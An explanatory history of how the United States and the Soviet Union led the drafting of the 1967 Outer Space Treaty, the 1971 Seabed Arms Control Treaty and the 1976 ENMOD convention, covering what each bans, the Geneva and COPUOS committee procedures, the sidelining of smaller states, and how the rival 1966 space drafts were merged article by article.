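# How the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Outer Space, Seabed and Environmental Modification treaties

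## What are the three treaties, and in what sense were they drafted jointly?

Between 1966 and 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of three treaties that limit military use of what were then new technologies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The Seabed Arms Control Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which the UN General Assembly approved in 1976, bars its members from using natural processes as weapons against one another. All three began as U.S. and Soviet texts. A committee linked to the United Nations, which included smaller states, then negotiated over them, and any government could join the finished treaties.

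Each treaty is a pre-emptive ban, a prohibition that states agree on before anyone has widely deployed the weapon or practice in question. In a message of 18 March 1969 on the Geneva disarmament talks, President Richard Nixon argued that a seabed agreement, like the earlier ones on Antarctica and space, would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Such bans are easier to agree on because no state has to scrap missiles or disband units. They also invite suspicion, since a government may be giving up only what it never wanted. The seabed option, at least, had been studied. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had considered putting large missiles on the ocean floor, in silos or on crawling vehicles at the end of a control cable.

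### What the treaties forbid and allow

The central rule of the Outer Space Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, is that no party may station weapons of mass destruction in space. These include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and others of comparable effect. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, states also may not build bases or fortifications, test any type of weapon, hold manoeuvres or claim sovereignty, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Outer Space*. The treaty still allows states to orbit reconnaissance satellites and even conventional weapons, and to keep a military space force. They may also send a ballistic missile through space on the way to its target, because such a missile is not stationed there.

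The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October 1967, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which gives the dates with its collection of the negotiating records. The Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) negotiated the treaty. COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties as of 1 January 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* adds Latvia in May and Malaysia in October 2025, bringing the total to 118.

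Parties to the Outer Space Treaty also still defend its terms. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, is part of Colombia. By November 2025 ten governments, including the United States and Russia, had rejected the declaration, most of them citing Article II, which rules out national appropriation of space.

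The Seabed Arms Control Treaty is narrower. It bans its parties from placing weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) wide. It does not ban conventional arms or the sensors that navies lay to track submarines. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, the United States wanted a narrow rule because submarine systems and other technologies were vital to its defence. Each party monitors the others by its own means and may go to the UN Security Council if consultation leaves serious doubts, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another Washington group. The UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* dates the treaty to 11 February 1971 and its entry into force to 18 May 1972. As of October 2018, it had 94 parties, and another 21 states had signed but not ratified it.

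ENMOD works differently from the other two, because it restricts a kind of conduct and names no forbidden place. In Article I of the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976), to give ENMOD the start of its official title, each party promises not to make hostile use of environmental modification techniques. Article II defines these as techniques that change the dynamics, composition or structure of the Earth or of outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". Several conditions narrow the promise:

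- The effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe".
- The technique must serve as the means of destruction, damage or injury.
- The victim must be another party, so a state outside the convention has no protection under Article I.

The promise also covers only the use of such techniques. Article I does not stop a government from researching them or building the equipment, and Article III expressly exempts peaceful uses.

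A bomb that poisons a river as a side effect therefore falls under other law. For this reason, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, pairs ENMOD with Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. ENMOD forbids using the environment as a weapon, while Protocol I forbids damaging it in war. The thresholds also differ, because Protocol I requires the damage to be widespread, long-term *and* severe, while ENMOD requires only one of the three.

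ENMOD opened for signature on 18 May 1977 and entered into force on 5 October 1978. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 parties, far fewer than the Outer Space Treaty, and they seem to have little interest in it. They met to review the convention in 1984 and 1992. The Secretary-General later asked whether they wanted a third conference. Ten requests would have obliged him to call one, but he received fewer.

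### From draft to law

The American and Soviet delegations *tabled* a draft of ENMOD, meaning they formally submitted it for negotiation, at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD) in Geneva in August 1975. The committee's members negotiated the wording and finished in 1976 with a modified text and four Understandings, which are notes interpreting Articles I, II, III and VIII. The Understandings are part of the negotiating record, not the convention itself, and the CCD sent them to the General Assembly with its report in September 1976.

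The Assembly's part is to *commend* the text, which means that it endorses the treaty and asks states to join. It did so for ENMOD on 10 December 1976, by 96 votes to 8 with 30 abstentions. The Outer Space Treaty had gone through without a single vote against, on 19 December 1966. Neither vote bound any state, and a unanimous one is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, counted 79 signatures at the time of writing and only five ratifications. (Both men were lawyers at NASA, the American space agency, and wrote in a personal capacity.)

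A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. *Ratification* makes the commitment binding, usually after a parliament or senate has consented, and is completed when the government deposits a document with the treaty's keeper, called the depositary. States that missed the signature period can join later by *accession*, a single step with the same legal effect. Most of ENMOD's 78 parties joined late. Of the 48 states that signed, 16 have never ratified, so only 32 parties are original signatories and the other 46 joined after the signature period.

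The Seabed Treaty needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of its three depositaries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Any one of the three could have held the treaty up indefinitely, but all three deposited their ratifications on 18 May 1972, and it took effect that day. ENMOD has the UN Secretary-General as its depositary, and any twenty governments could bring it into force, so formally it did not need either superpower.

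### Three ways of drafting together

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of all three treaties, which histories often describe as joint Soviet-American products. But the two countries followed a different procedure for each treaty, and only one of the three procedures produced a joint draft in the strict sense.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wrote their own draft of the outer space treaty, with different wording and scope, and only the resulting text was joint. The 28 members of the Legal Subcommittee considered both drafts and merged them article by article. They began in Geneva on 12 July 1966, broke off on 4 August, and met again in New York for five days from 12 September. According to Dembling and Arons, the subcommittee settled most of the text at this session. A few issues were left for bilateral talks and for discussions at the General Assembly that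 autumn, and on 8 December President Lyndon Johnson announced that the text was complete. Other members also contributed wording. The records that UNOOSA has collected include proposals and amendments from Brazil, India, Japan, Italy, Australia, Britain and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt), along with a larger number from the two superpowers.

The seabed talks also opened with rival drafts, in the spring of 1969, but these were further apart. The Soviet draft banned all military activity beyond 12 miles from shore. The American draft banned only weapons of mass destruction, but started at three miles. The two delegations, rather than the committee, reconciled them in a single *joint draft* under both their names in October 1969, and the negotiation from then on was about that text. The finished treaty looks like a trade between the first drafts, combining the American list of weapons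 with the Soviet distance from the coast.

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained over the Environmental Modification treaty before they submitted anything to the committee. They agreed in July 1974 to hold bilateral discussions, held three rounds in 1974 and 1975, and in August 1975 separately submitted identical drafts, whose text was already a compromise between them.

The difference matters most to the other delegations. A delegate who faces two rival drafts can back the better clause from either side, and each superpower has a reason to seek that support. When the drafts are identical, the delegate has to persuade both governments to reopen a deal they have already made. The CCD still produced a changed text in 1976, which suggests that this was difficult but possible. Some negotiators also tried to clarify or remove the words "widespread, long-lasting or severe", but UNODA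 notes that they never found consensus for it, either then or at the later review conferences.

### What the drafters borrowed

Little in the three treaties was wholly new in 1966. The oldest model was the Antarctic Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other states signed in Washington in 1959. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon, but allows military personnel and equipment to be used for research. The Outer Space Treaty's list of what is forbidden on the Moon is nearly a copy of this one. Dembling and Arons found that both the American and the Soviet space drafts contained provisions "quite obviously based upon" the Antarctic ones, which helps explain how the two rival texts could be merged within months.

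The Outer Space Treaty could go further on sovereignty than its model, the Antarctic Treaty. Seven countries already claimed parts of Antarctica, so Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty bars new claims but leaves the existing ones as they were. Nobody owned any part of the Moon. An early Soviet spacecraft had struck it with a Soviet flag on board, and lawyers debated the legal significance, but Moscow never tried to base a claim on it. A complete ban on appropriation therefore required no government to give up anything it held.

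In September 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that states make no claims on celestial bodies, conduct no warlike activities there, and put no weapons of mass destruction into orbit, with the United Nations verifying every launch. The Outer Space Treaty later included all of this except the UN check on launches. In December 1961, the Assembly adopted part of Eisenhower's proposal in resolution 1721, which the United States had proposed. Under the resolution, space and celestial bodies were free for all to explore, and no state could appropriate them.

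In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two powers close to nuclear war. The crisis gave both governments reasons to limit where they competed, since they had seen how quickly weapons in a new place could lead to a confrontation. Putting missiles in more places would also cost more money, and an agreement about places that neither had yet armed let them cooperate without touching the arsenals they relied on. Within about a year they had set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, signed a test ban and backed a UN resolution against weapons in orbit. The timing fits this account but does not prove it, since Eisenhower's proposal came two years before the crisis. The détente of the 1970s is probably the better explanation for ENMOD, which came more than a decade later.

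The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It forbids explosions anywhere else, which in practice means underground, only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. According to the COPUOS table, it had 126 parties at the start of 2025, more than any of the three later treaties. Dembling and Arons point out that it had already settled a large question for the space negotiators, since a nuclear test on the Moon breaks the treaty whether the Moon counts as part of "outer space" or as some other environment. The delegates of 1966 could build on states' earlier agreement to give up one activity of "immense military significance" in space.

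Two General Assembly resolutions followed that autumn. According to the International Trade Centre's summary, Resolution 1884, of 17 October 1963, called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit or install them on celestial bodies. Resolution 1962 (a serial number, not a year), which the Assembly adopted unanimously on 13 December 1963, is a declaration of legal principles for space. It repeats the rules on free exploration and non-appropriation in nearly the words that the treaty would use. Neither resolution had the force of a treaty, but Dembling and Arons argue that the declaration was evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding. They also argue that the countries involved in space exploration had reached a general consensus on those principles more than two and a half years before the 1966 session opened. If they are right,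 much of the remaining work was to turn agreed principles into binding obligations, which is easier than finding the principles.

Diplomats still cite both resolutions, sometimes for broader principles than the texts support. COPUOS's *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025) records that some delegations cited them in May 2025 for the principle that nobody should place weapons "of any kind" in space. Resolution 1884 covers only weapons of mass destruction, and the Outer Space Treaty kept that limit.

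## How did the negotiating committees work, and who controlled them?

The Seabed Treaty and ENMOD went through a disarmament committee in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union had jointly set up and chaired. The Outer Space Treaty went through COPUOS, which neither of them chaired. The two governments largely controlled the timetable in both committees, and either could block wording it firmly opposed. Other members could usually change a draft only by persuading the two powers to change it.

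### The Geneva committee and its co-chairmen

In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks, and later that year they agreed on who should take part. Each brought four allies, and together they added eight non-aligned states. The resulting Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) first met in Geneva in 1962. It replaced a Ten-Nation Committee that had included only members of the two alliances, and which UNODA's *Conference on Disarmament* dates to 1960.

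The committee began to admit more states in 1969 and became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD). It eventually had 31 members, according to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. France left its seat empty. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976) listed the other thirty members, and fifteen of them were non-aligned, up from eight of the original eighteen.

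The American and Soviet delegates remained permanent co-chairmen after the committee was enlarged, but members took turns presiding over meetings. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Sixty-Seventh Meeting* (1978), for example, names Inga Thorsson of Sweden as chairman for the day. The co-chairmen had influence because they recommended the agenda, negotiated with each other in private, showed drafts to their allies, tabled texts for the committee, and drafted its annual report to the General Assembly.

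The agenda restricted the other members least. The committee adopted one in August 1968, on the co-chairmen's recommendation, and was still using it eight years later. It had four broad headings, from the nuclear arms race to general and complete disarmament, and mentioned the seabed as an example under "other collateral measures". The co-chairmen noted in it that any delegation could raise any disarmament subject at any meeting. Nearly all the delegates called for a ban on all nuclear tests, and they could do so as often as they liked, but they could not start a real negotiation without a draft that both powers were willing to discuss.

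The annual report mattered because most UN members had no seat in Geneva and followed the talks through it. The co-chairmen drafted it until 1976, when the fifteen non-aligned delegations persuaded the committee to have the UN Secretariat draft that year's report. The new rules required the Secretariat to include the significant views delegations had expressed on each subject and to circulate the draft at least two weeks before the session closed.

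### How a text reached the table

American diplomatic cables about the seabed treaty record the order in which governments saw a draft. The Soviet co-chairman presented a new text on 19 August 1969, late in the session, and Washington took more than three weeks to answer. The US arms control agency wrote the instructions for the next step, and the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and several State Department offices then had to clear them.

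The US State Department sent *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969) to the American mission at NATO on 11 September. The department wanted the mission to circulate an American counter-draft the next day and get a "green light" from the allies by 15 September. The American co-chairman would start negotiating the draft with his Soviet counterpart only after the allies had agreed. The department promised to consult NATO again before the two co-chairmen tabled anything.

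The other members of the Geneva committee were waiting past their normal closing date for the American answer, and they would see a text only after the two co-chairmen had agreed on one. The State Department told its embassies not to mention one point, about vehicles that can move only along the seabed, unless an ally asked. It also saw an advantage in using the Geneva committee, which was relatively free of the "extraneous political pressures" of the General Assembly.

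By the following spring the two powers had a joint draft, other states had criticised it, and the co-chairmen were preparing a revised version. The US State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970) sets out the timetable:

- On 13 April the Soviet co-chairman handed the revised text to the American co-chairman in Geneva.
- On 14 April Washington sent instructions to its NATO mission, the NATO capitals, Geneva and Tokyo.
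- On 21 April, or on 22 April at the latest, the mission was to obtain the agreement of the NATO Council, where the allied governments are represented.
- On 23 April the co-chairmen were to table the text as their new joint draft, and they did.

In Geneva, the American delegation was also to brief a group that the State Department called the "Western Five plus Japan", so that allied delegates on the committee had the draft and an explanation of it before it was tabled. The two co-chairmen also coordinated their speeches. The United Arab Republic was worried about a state's right to take a complaint directly to the UN Security Council, so the Soviet delegate, Roshchin, planned to say that the treaty left this right intact. Washington accepted his wording but did not want to repeat it exactly, so it gave its own delegate a parallel sentence. Such statements become part of a treaty's negotiating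 history, which governments later use to interpret it.

It is hard to tell from this how much power the allies had. They had about a week to consider a text that would bind them too, and Washington had fixed the tabling date before the Council met, so it evidently did not expect a refusal. But the allies had already discussed most of the changes the previous autumn, and the new draft included small improvements from Britain, Belgium and Japan. Belgium had no seat on the committee, but as a NATO member it could edit the text before the committee's non-aligned members had seen the new version.

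The non-aligned states still had some influence. The larger changes in the April draft came from working papers that Argentina, Canada and Mexico had submitted at the General Assembly in 1969. The United States had adopted these proposals and pressed the Soviet Union to accept them, and the US State Department now described the Soviet reply as "virtually complete acceptance". An amendment from a smaller state could therefore succeed once one co-chairman had adopted it and persuaded the other to accept it. The cables are American and contain much less about how Moscow consulted its allies.

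### The space committee

All 28 members of COPUOS also sat on its Legal Subcommittee. Manfred Lachs, a Polish jurist, chaired the subcommittee, and Kurt Waldheim, the Austrian diplomat who later became UN Secretary-General, chaired the full committee. Both bodies decided by consensus, which in practice meant that the chairman asked for objections and treated silence as agreement. Formally, Chad had the same power to block a text as the United States and the Soviet Union.

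In *The exclusive making of space law*, van Eijk (2025) argues that it is a myth that this arrangement was unusually egalitarian, as lawyers have often said in praise of it. Van Eijk compared the UN's official record with documents from several countries' diplomatic archives for 1957 to 1967. On this account, the two powers did not need to hold the chair because they could work through whoever did. For example, on 17 June 1966 they privately agreed that the Legal Subcommittee should meet in Geneva about three weeks later, and left Waldheim to arrange it with the other members. Two months later they had him replace a coming session of the full committee with another subcommittee meeting, at less than two weeks' notice.

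Here too, diplomats consulted countries by rank. When the treaty talks began in June 1966, American diplomats first gave a frank account to Britain, Canada and Australia. They planned a "less candid but fairly complete briefing" for a larger group of members they called the Friendly Fifteen. Chad, Sierra Leone, Morocco and India took part in neither bloc's consultations and received drafts at the committee meeting, if they could attend.

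### Who was left out

Washington and Moscow had also bargained over who could join. The first space committee, in 1958, had 18 members. Western governments said they had chosen them for their scientific capacity. The Soviet Union wanted equal numbers for the two blocs and boycotted the committee until 1962. The membership rose to 24 in 1959 and to 28 in December 1961, when Chad, Morocco, Sierra Leone and Mongolia joined. Nigeria had wanted one of the African seats, but Moscow apparently vetoed its membership less than 36 hours before the vote, and Sierra Leone's name had to be added to the printed resolutions by hand. The committee did not grow again until the 1970s, after states had concluded most of the UN space treaties.

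Some governments also had trouble making full use of their seats. Chad's ambassador to Washington, Adam Malick Sow, simultaneously represented his country in COPUOS, both its subcommittees and a committee of the General Assembly. In June 1962 he was Chad's only delegate at a meeting of space scientists in Geneva, and he left two weeks early to prepare for the Assembly. The UN did not pay for travel to such meetings. New York was cheaper to reach, but landlords there and in Washington refused Black diplomats or overcharged them, which limited how many staff African missions could keep. Chad's embassy had two full-time employees in 1962 and three in 1966. Delegates who worked in French or Spanish sometimes received key documents weeks after the committee had approved them.

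Chad missed the 1966 sessions of both the committee and the Legal Subcommittee, so it took no part in the formal negotiation of the Outer Space Treaty. Sierra Leone missed half of the subcommittee's meetings that year. Under a rule that treats silence as agreement, their absence counted as consent. American diplomats had noticed such absences as early as 1963, when one reported that the smaller countries showed little interest in the proceedings. Van Eijk's explanation, that they lacked the resources to attend, is better, at least for Chad and Sierra Leone. Sierra Leone spoke often in 1962 and 1963, and its delegate told the committee that his country had neither the money nor the staff to attend easily in either host city.

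States outside the committee had still less say. The White House gave the finished treaty to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 9 December 1966. The UN Secretariat got its copy on 13 December, and delegates in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, got theirs on 15 December and approved the treaty the next day. These states therefore had very little time to examine the text, and no chance to change it, before the General Assembly's unanimous vote on 19 December.

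The evidence is strong on who attended the negotiations and when they saw the drafts, but weaker on whether broader attendance would have produced a different treaty. India attended and argued hard for a ban on all military use of space, but did not get one. In July 1966 its delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a complete draft treaty, but Lebanon's representative persuaded him not to submit it because it might upset the cooperation between the two powers. Nobody has found that draft. India and Egypt did submit proposals in 1966, however, so states outside the private talks could at least propose wording. Van Eijk does not claim that space lawmaking was unusually exclusive for its time, or that American officials deliberately exploited segregation.

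Defenders of the system could point out that no treaty would bind the United States or the Soviet Union without its consent. Yugoslavia's delegate, a critic of the system, told the Geneva committee in 1976 that no progress was possible until the two powers had reconciled their views. He was surely right, since a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit would have restrained hardly anybody if neither space power had joined. But a government can protect itself from an unwelcome treaty by refusing to sign, without also picking the other members or calling meetings at three weeks' notice. The Yugoslav delegate added that progress also depended on methods of work.

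A better argument for the small committee is that, as van Eijk accepts, COPUOS produced many more binding treaties before it admitted more of the developing world than it has since. Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel, a prominent space lawyer, thought it was perhaps good that early delegates seemed less aware of the political, military and economic interests at stake, because the treaty might otherwise have been narrower or won fewer parties. The small membership was not necessarily the reason for the higher output, since the early committee was also writing rules for places where almost nobody was yet active.

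### The end of the co-chairmanship

In Geneva, by contrast, the non-aligned states were well represented, but they felt that the two powers left them little to negotiate. Alva Myrdal, who had taken part in disarmament talks for twelve years, wrote in 1976 that the superpowers were in "a kind of conspiracy". She thought they only appeared to struggle against each other and wanted to make their minor mutual concessions undisturbed by everyone else. Juda (1978), in *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare*, quotes her and describes a growing division in arms control between rich and poor countries, alongside the one between East and West.

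The committee held six informal meetings on its procedures in March and April 1976. The fifteen non-aligned members asked for a sub-committee to do the detailed work, a Secretariat draft of the annual report, and fuller public summaries of the meetings. Sweden went further and called a change in the co-chairmanship long overdue. It proposed a steering group of four, two from the Western and socialist groups and two from the non-aligned, with a new chairman every year.

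The United States doubted that new procedures would bring progress on substance, and wanted one comprehensive review instead of separate changes. East Germany argued that the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament had never had trouble finding a method of work once governments agreed in principle. Iran, itself a non-aligned member, thought that reform could make only a marginal difference. In July the members agreed on a compromise for that year only, which included a working group on the ENMOD draft with a different chairman at each meeting. At the end of the session, the Soviet Union said the summer's work was fresh proof that the procedures were adequate. Mexico thought the working group had proved useful, but complained that the committee had made no significant or permanent change to its procedures.

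That December the General Assembly added a pointed sentence to its resolution commending ENMOD, saying that future drafts from the committee should result from "a process of effective negotiations" and take account of the interests of all states. Eleven days later it voted to hold a special session on disarmament, which the non-aligned governments had requested. All 149 UN members sent delegations to the session in New York in May and June 1978.

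Few governments there defended the co-chairmanship in its existing form. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France wanted to replace the CCD with a body in which all participants had equal standing, and offered to take part in it. Britain's prime minister, James Callaghan, preferred to keep the CCD but put reform of the co-chairmanship first on his list of improvements. He also hoped to bring in France and China. So the case for change rested partly on fairness and partly on the practical concern that a committee run by the Americans and Soviets would struggle to attract the other nuclear powers. According to GAO, China said afterwards that the superpowers had obstructed the reform to keep control.

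By 16 June a working group of the UN General Assembly (1978) had a text under which the chair would rotate among all members and the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament would disband. On 30 June the Assembly adopted by consensus a final document that created a Committee on Disarmament with a new chairman every month. Its forty members were the five nuclear-weapon states and 35 others.

The Committee on Disarmament (1979) adopted rules that gave the co-chairmen's formal duties to a monthly chairman. The chairman drafted the agenda, the programme of work and the report to the General Assembly, with help from a UN-appointed secretary. From January 1979, the chair rotated among all forty members in English alphabetical order. States without a seat gained the right to submit proposals on subjects under negotiation and to take part in discussing them.

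The rules did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from meeting privately or bringing a finished text to the committee. They also kept the consensus requirement, so each of the forty members could block a decision. New Zealand still thought the new committee too unrepresentative, and Turkey regretted that the rules provided for rotating the chair but not the membership. The Conference on Disarmament now has 65 members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*.

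## How were the rival 1966 drafts merged into the Outer Space Treaty?

The United States and the Soviet Union merged their drafts between June and December 1966. The treaty took its scope and most of its wording from the Soviet draft. The rules on reporting from the Moon and on visiting other countries' stations there came from the American draft, although the Soviet delegation accepted them only in a weaker form. The talks nearly failed over ground stations for tracking spacecraft, an issue that had little to do with weapons. The two governments settled it in private after the committee's session had ended.

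### From two proposals to two drafts

On 7 May 1966 President Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union were both preparing to land people on the Moon, and he wanted rules in place first. Under his proposal no country could claim territory there, and scientists could work freely. States would study how to avoid contamination, and their astronauts would help one another. Nobody could station weapons of mass destruction there, test weapons or hold military manoeuvres. Two days later Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, asked Waldheim to convene the Legal Subcommittee early.

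The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal that reached the UN Secretary-General on 30 May. His four principles were close to Johnson's, but he also wanted to keep military "installations of any kind" off the Moon, wording that later caused trouble. He asked for a debate in the General Assembly that autumn and did not mention the subcommittee. Both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June, still to different UN bodies. The next day the Soviet side agreed not to wait for the Assembly and offered to start talks before 12 July, the date Washington had suggested. According to Dembling and Arons, the Soviets then accepted the American date in exchange for meeting in Geneva.

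The delegates in Geneva first argued about which draft to work from. Platon Morozov, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted to start from the Soviet text and said that the titles alone showed it was broader. Goldberg wanted to examine both. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1966), Krishna Rao of India said that agreement between the two powers did not oblige others to share their opinion, and that a third text might emerge from the debate. The subcommittee postponed the question and later went through the two drafts together, article by article.

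### Why the treaty covers all of outer space

The American draft applied only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft applied to all of outer space. The difference mattered most for weapons. On 13 July the Austrian delegate, Zemanek, read out the two clauses on nuclear weapons. The Soviet clause banned them "in orbit around the earth", on celestial bodies and anywhere else in space, while the American clause banned them "on or near a celestial body", which might have covered orbits around the Moon but was hardly meant to cover orbits around the Earth. The treaty's best-known rule, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore came from the Soviet draft, although Eisenhower had proposed the same thing in 1960 and the General Assembly had called for it in 1963.

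The Soviet Union's allies supported the broader scope of the Soviet draft, and so did India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico. They argued that several of the proposed articles would be very hard to apply if the treaty covered only celestial bodies, and Dembling and Arons thought this argument cogent. The articles on rescue and liability are examples, because every astronaut in 1966 flew close to the Earth, and any wreckage that caused damage on the ground would come from there too.

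Before the article-by-article reading began, Goldberg accepted that the treaty should include outer space "along the lines of the U.S.S.R. draft". In return, Morozov said he was prepared to consider provisions that the Soviet text lacked, meaning the American ones on reporting scientific information and on free access to celestial bodies. The exchange was uneven, since the United States had made a concession and the Soviet Union had only agreed to consider one. But the concession was probably minor for Washington, because the United States had already accepted the 1963 resolution against weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

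By 3 August Goldberg was unhappy with the result. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966), he complained that his delegation had accepted a fundamental part of the Soviet draft early on, in good faith, but that the Soviet Union had not accepted all the key points of the American one. Morozov protested that he had taken up many American ideas in principle, but that the Americans wanted him to accept their exact wording.

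### Which draft each article came from

The table follows Dembling and Arons's account of each article's origin, except that it traces Article IV, on weapons, to both drafts. Dembling and Arons trace it to Articles 8 and 9 of the American draft, but they also report that the United States accepted the first sentence of the Soviet Article IV. The clauses that Zemanek read out confirm that the ban on weapons in Earth orbit came from the Soviet draft.

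| Treaty article | Subject | Main source | What the negotiators changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Free exploration, for the benefit of all countries | Soviet preamble and Article I | Moved the reference to less developed countries out of the preamble |
| II | No national appropriation | Soviet Article II, almost identical to a sentence in American Article 1 | Minor wording |
| III | International law applies in space | Soviet Article III | Minor wording |
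| IV | Weapons and military activity | Soviet Article IV and American Articles 8 and 9 | Traded the word "installations" for the right to use military equipment |
| V | Help for astronauts | Soviet Article IX | Added an American duty to report dangers to astronauts |
| VI | States' responsibility for national activities, including private ones | Soviet Article VI | Replaced "bodies corporate" with "entities" |
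| VII | Liability for damage | Soviet Article VII | Minor wording |
| VIII | Control and ownership of space objects | Soviet Article V | Minor wording |
| IX | Contamination and harmful experiments | Soviet Article VIII and American Article 10 | Combined the two texts |
| X | Tracking of space flights | Soviet Article I | Reduced a duty to grant facilities to a duty to consider requests |
| XI | Reporting on activities | American Article 4 | Added "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" |
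| XII | Visits to stations on celestial bodies | American Article 6 | Dropped "at all times"; added reciprocity and advance notice |

The Soviet draft was the main source of eight of the twelve articles, and the American draft was the main source of two. Soviet influence was smaller than these counts suggest, because the Soviet drafters had copied much of their text from the General Assembly's 1963 declaration of legal principles. The United States had also supported that declaration, so Goldberg could usually accept the Soviet wording within minutes. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966), Krishna Rao traces all nine of the texts that the subcommittee approved in Geneva to the Assembly's two resolutions of 1963.

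Those nine texts became Articles I to IX. A working group approved the first on 27 July and the last on 2 August, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). Dembling and Arons date Articles II and III to 29 July, but the report gives 2 August for both. Only Article IV still had gaps. The harder disputes were about visits, reporting and tracking, on which the two governments had agreed much less beforehand.

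### Soldiers, equipment and "installations" on the Moon

Both powers agreed that the Moon should be used only for peaceful purposes, with no bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres. They also agreed that military personnel could do scientific work there, as they already did in Antarctica. When the Geneva session ended, the chairman's report printed Article IV with two expressions in square brackets, to show that the delegates had not accepted them. The Soviet Union wanted to add "installations" to the list of forbidden structures, and the United States wanted to add "and equipment" to the permission for military personnel.

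Morozov gave no real reason for insisting on "installations". Dembling and Arons suggest that the Russian words for "bases" and "fortifications" may not have covered every structure an army might build. The Americans thought "installations" was too vague, possibly because it could include a research station that soldiers had built or lived in.

The dispute over equipment was more serious. Morozov said that allowing military equipment would create a loophole, even if states claimed to be using it for research. Goldberg replied that much space equipment came from military research, including the rockets that carried astronauts. He thought legality should depend on what a state used the equipment for. A rocket with a nuclear warhead would still be illegal on the Moon, because nobody could call it scientific equipment, and other countries could visit to check. Britain supported him.

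The two delegations were closer than they sounded. Morozov called the astronauts' rockets "an obvious case" and said that states should not send equipment to the Moon if it served exclusively military purposes. The delegations left the point open in Geneva and New York and settled it only in the final bargaining that autumn, when the United States accepted "installations" and the Soviet Union, in return, accepted equipment for peaceful exploration. Dembling and Arons think the result bars a state from putting any military equipment on a celestial body unless it can show that the equipment serves only peaceful exploration or use.

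### The gap between orbit and the Moon

The first paragraph of Article IV bans weapons of mass destruction everywhere in space. The second, which sets the rules on peaceful use, applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty therefore allows military satellites and conventional weapons in orbit.

The delegates saw this gap at the time. On 4 August Krishna Rao said that the whole treaty would be meaningless if it did not reserve all of outer space for peaceful purposes. He noticed that this article left out the phrase "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies", which the other articles used. A government could take the omission as a legal licence for non-peaceful use. Austria, Japan, Brazil and Mexico also asked at that meeting for the article to cover all of outer space, and Brazil argued that the narrower text went against earlier UN resolutions.

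Attempts to require the exclusively peaceful use of all outer space failed because neither power wanted this. Both had already launched satellites for military purposes, and a ban on military use would have drawn the subcommittee into questions that belonged to the disarmament talks. The Soviet delegate said that the issue was one of the matters left for after the treaty. India and Japan had been able to support the Soviet draft against the American one on the scope of the treaty, but both drafts had the same limit on peaceful use, so critics had no superpower draft to support. On 13 July, the Japanese delegate had said that he could accept the narrower rule because the treaty was urgent.

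Article III applies international law, including the UN Charter, to space, so Dembling and Arons conclude that any military use of space must be non-aggressive. This reading does little to address India's complaint, because it would allow everything the two powers were already doing in orbit.

India also tried to extend the right of inspection. The American draft let states visit one another's stations on celestial bodies. The Indian delegate wanted the clause to mention outer space too, because he expected states to build platforms there. The other delegations apparently did not take him seriously. As a result, the treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but gives no one a right to inspect objects there.

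### What the other delegations won and lost

The other members usually succeeded when one of the two powers had already written or adopted their idea. The best example is the statement that space exploration should benefit all countries "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". The Soviet draft had a similar reference in its preamble, where it was not binding. Brazil, India and the United Arab Republic, with support from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, had it moved into Article I.

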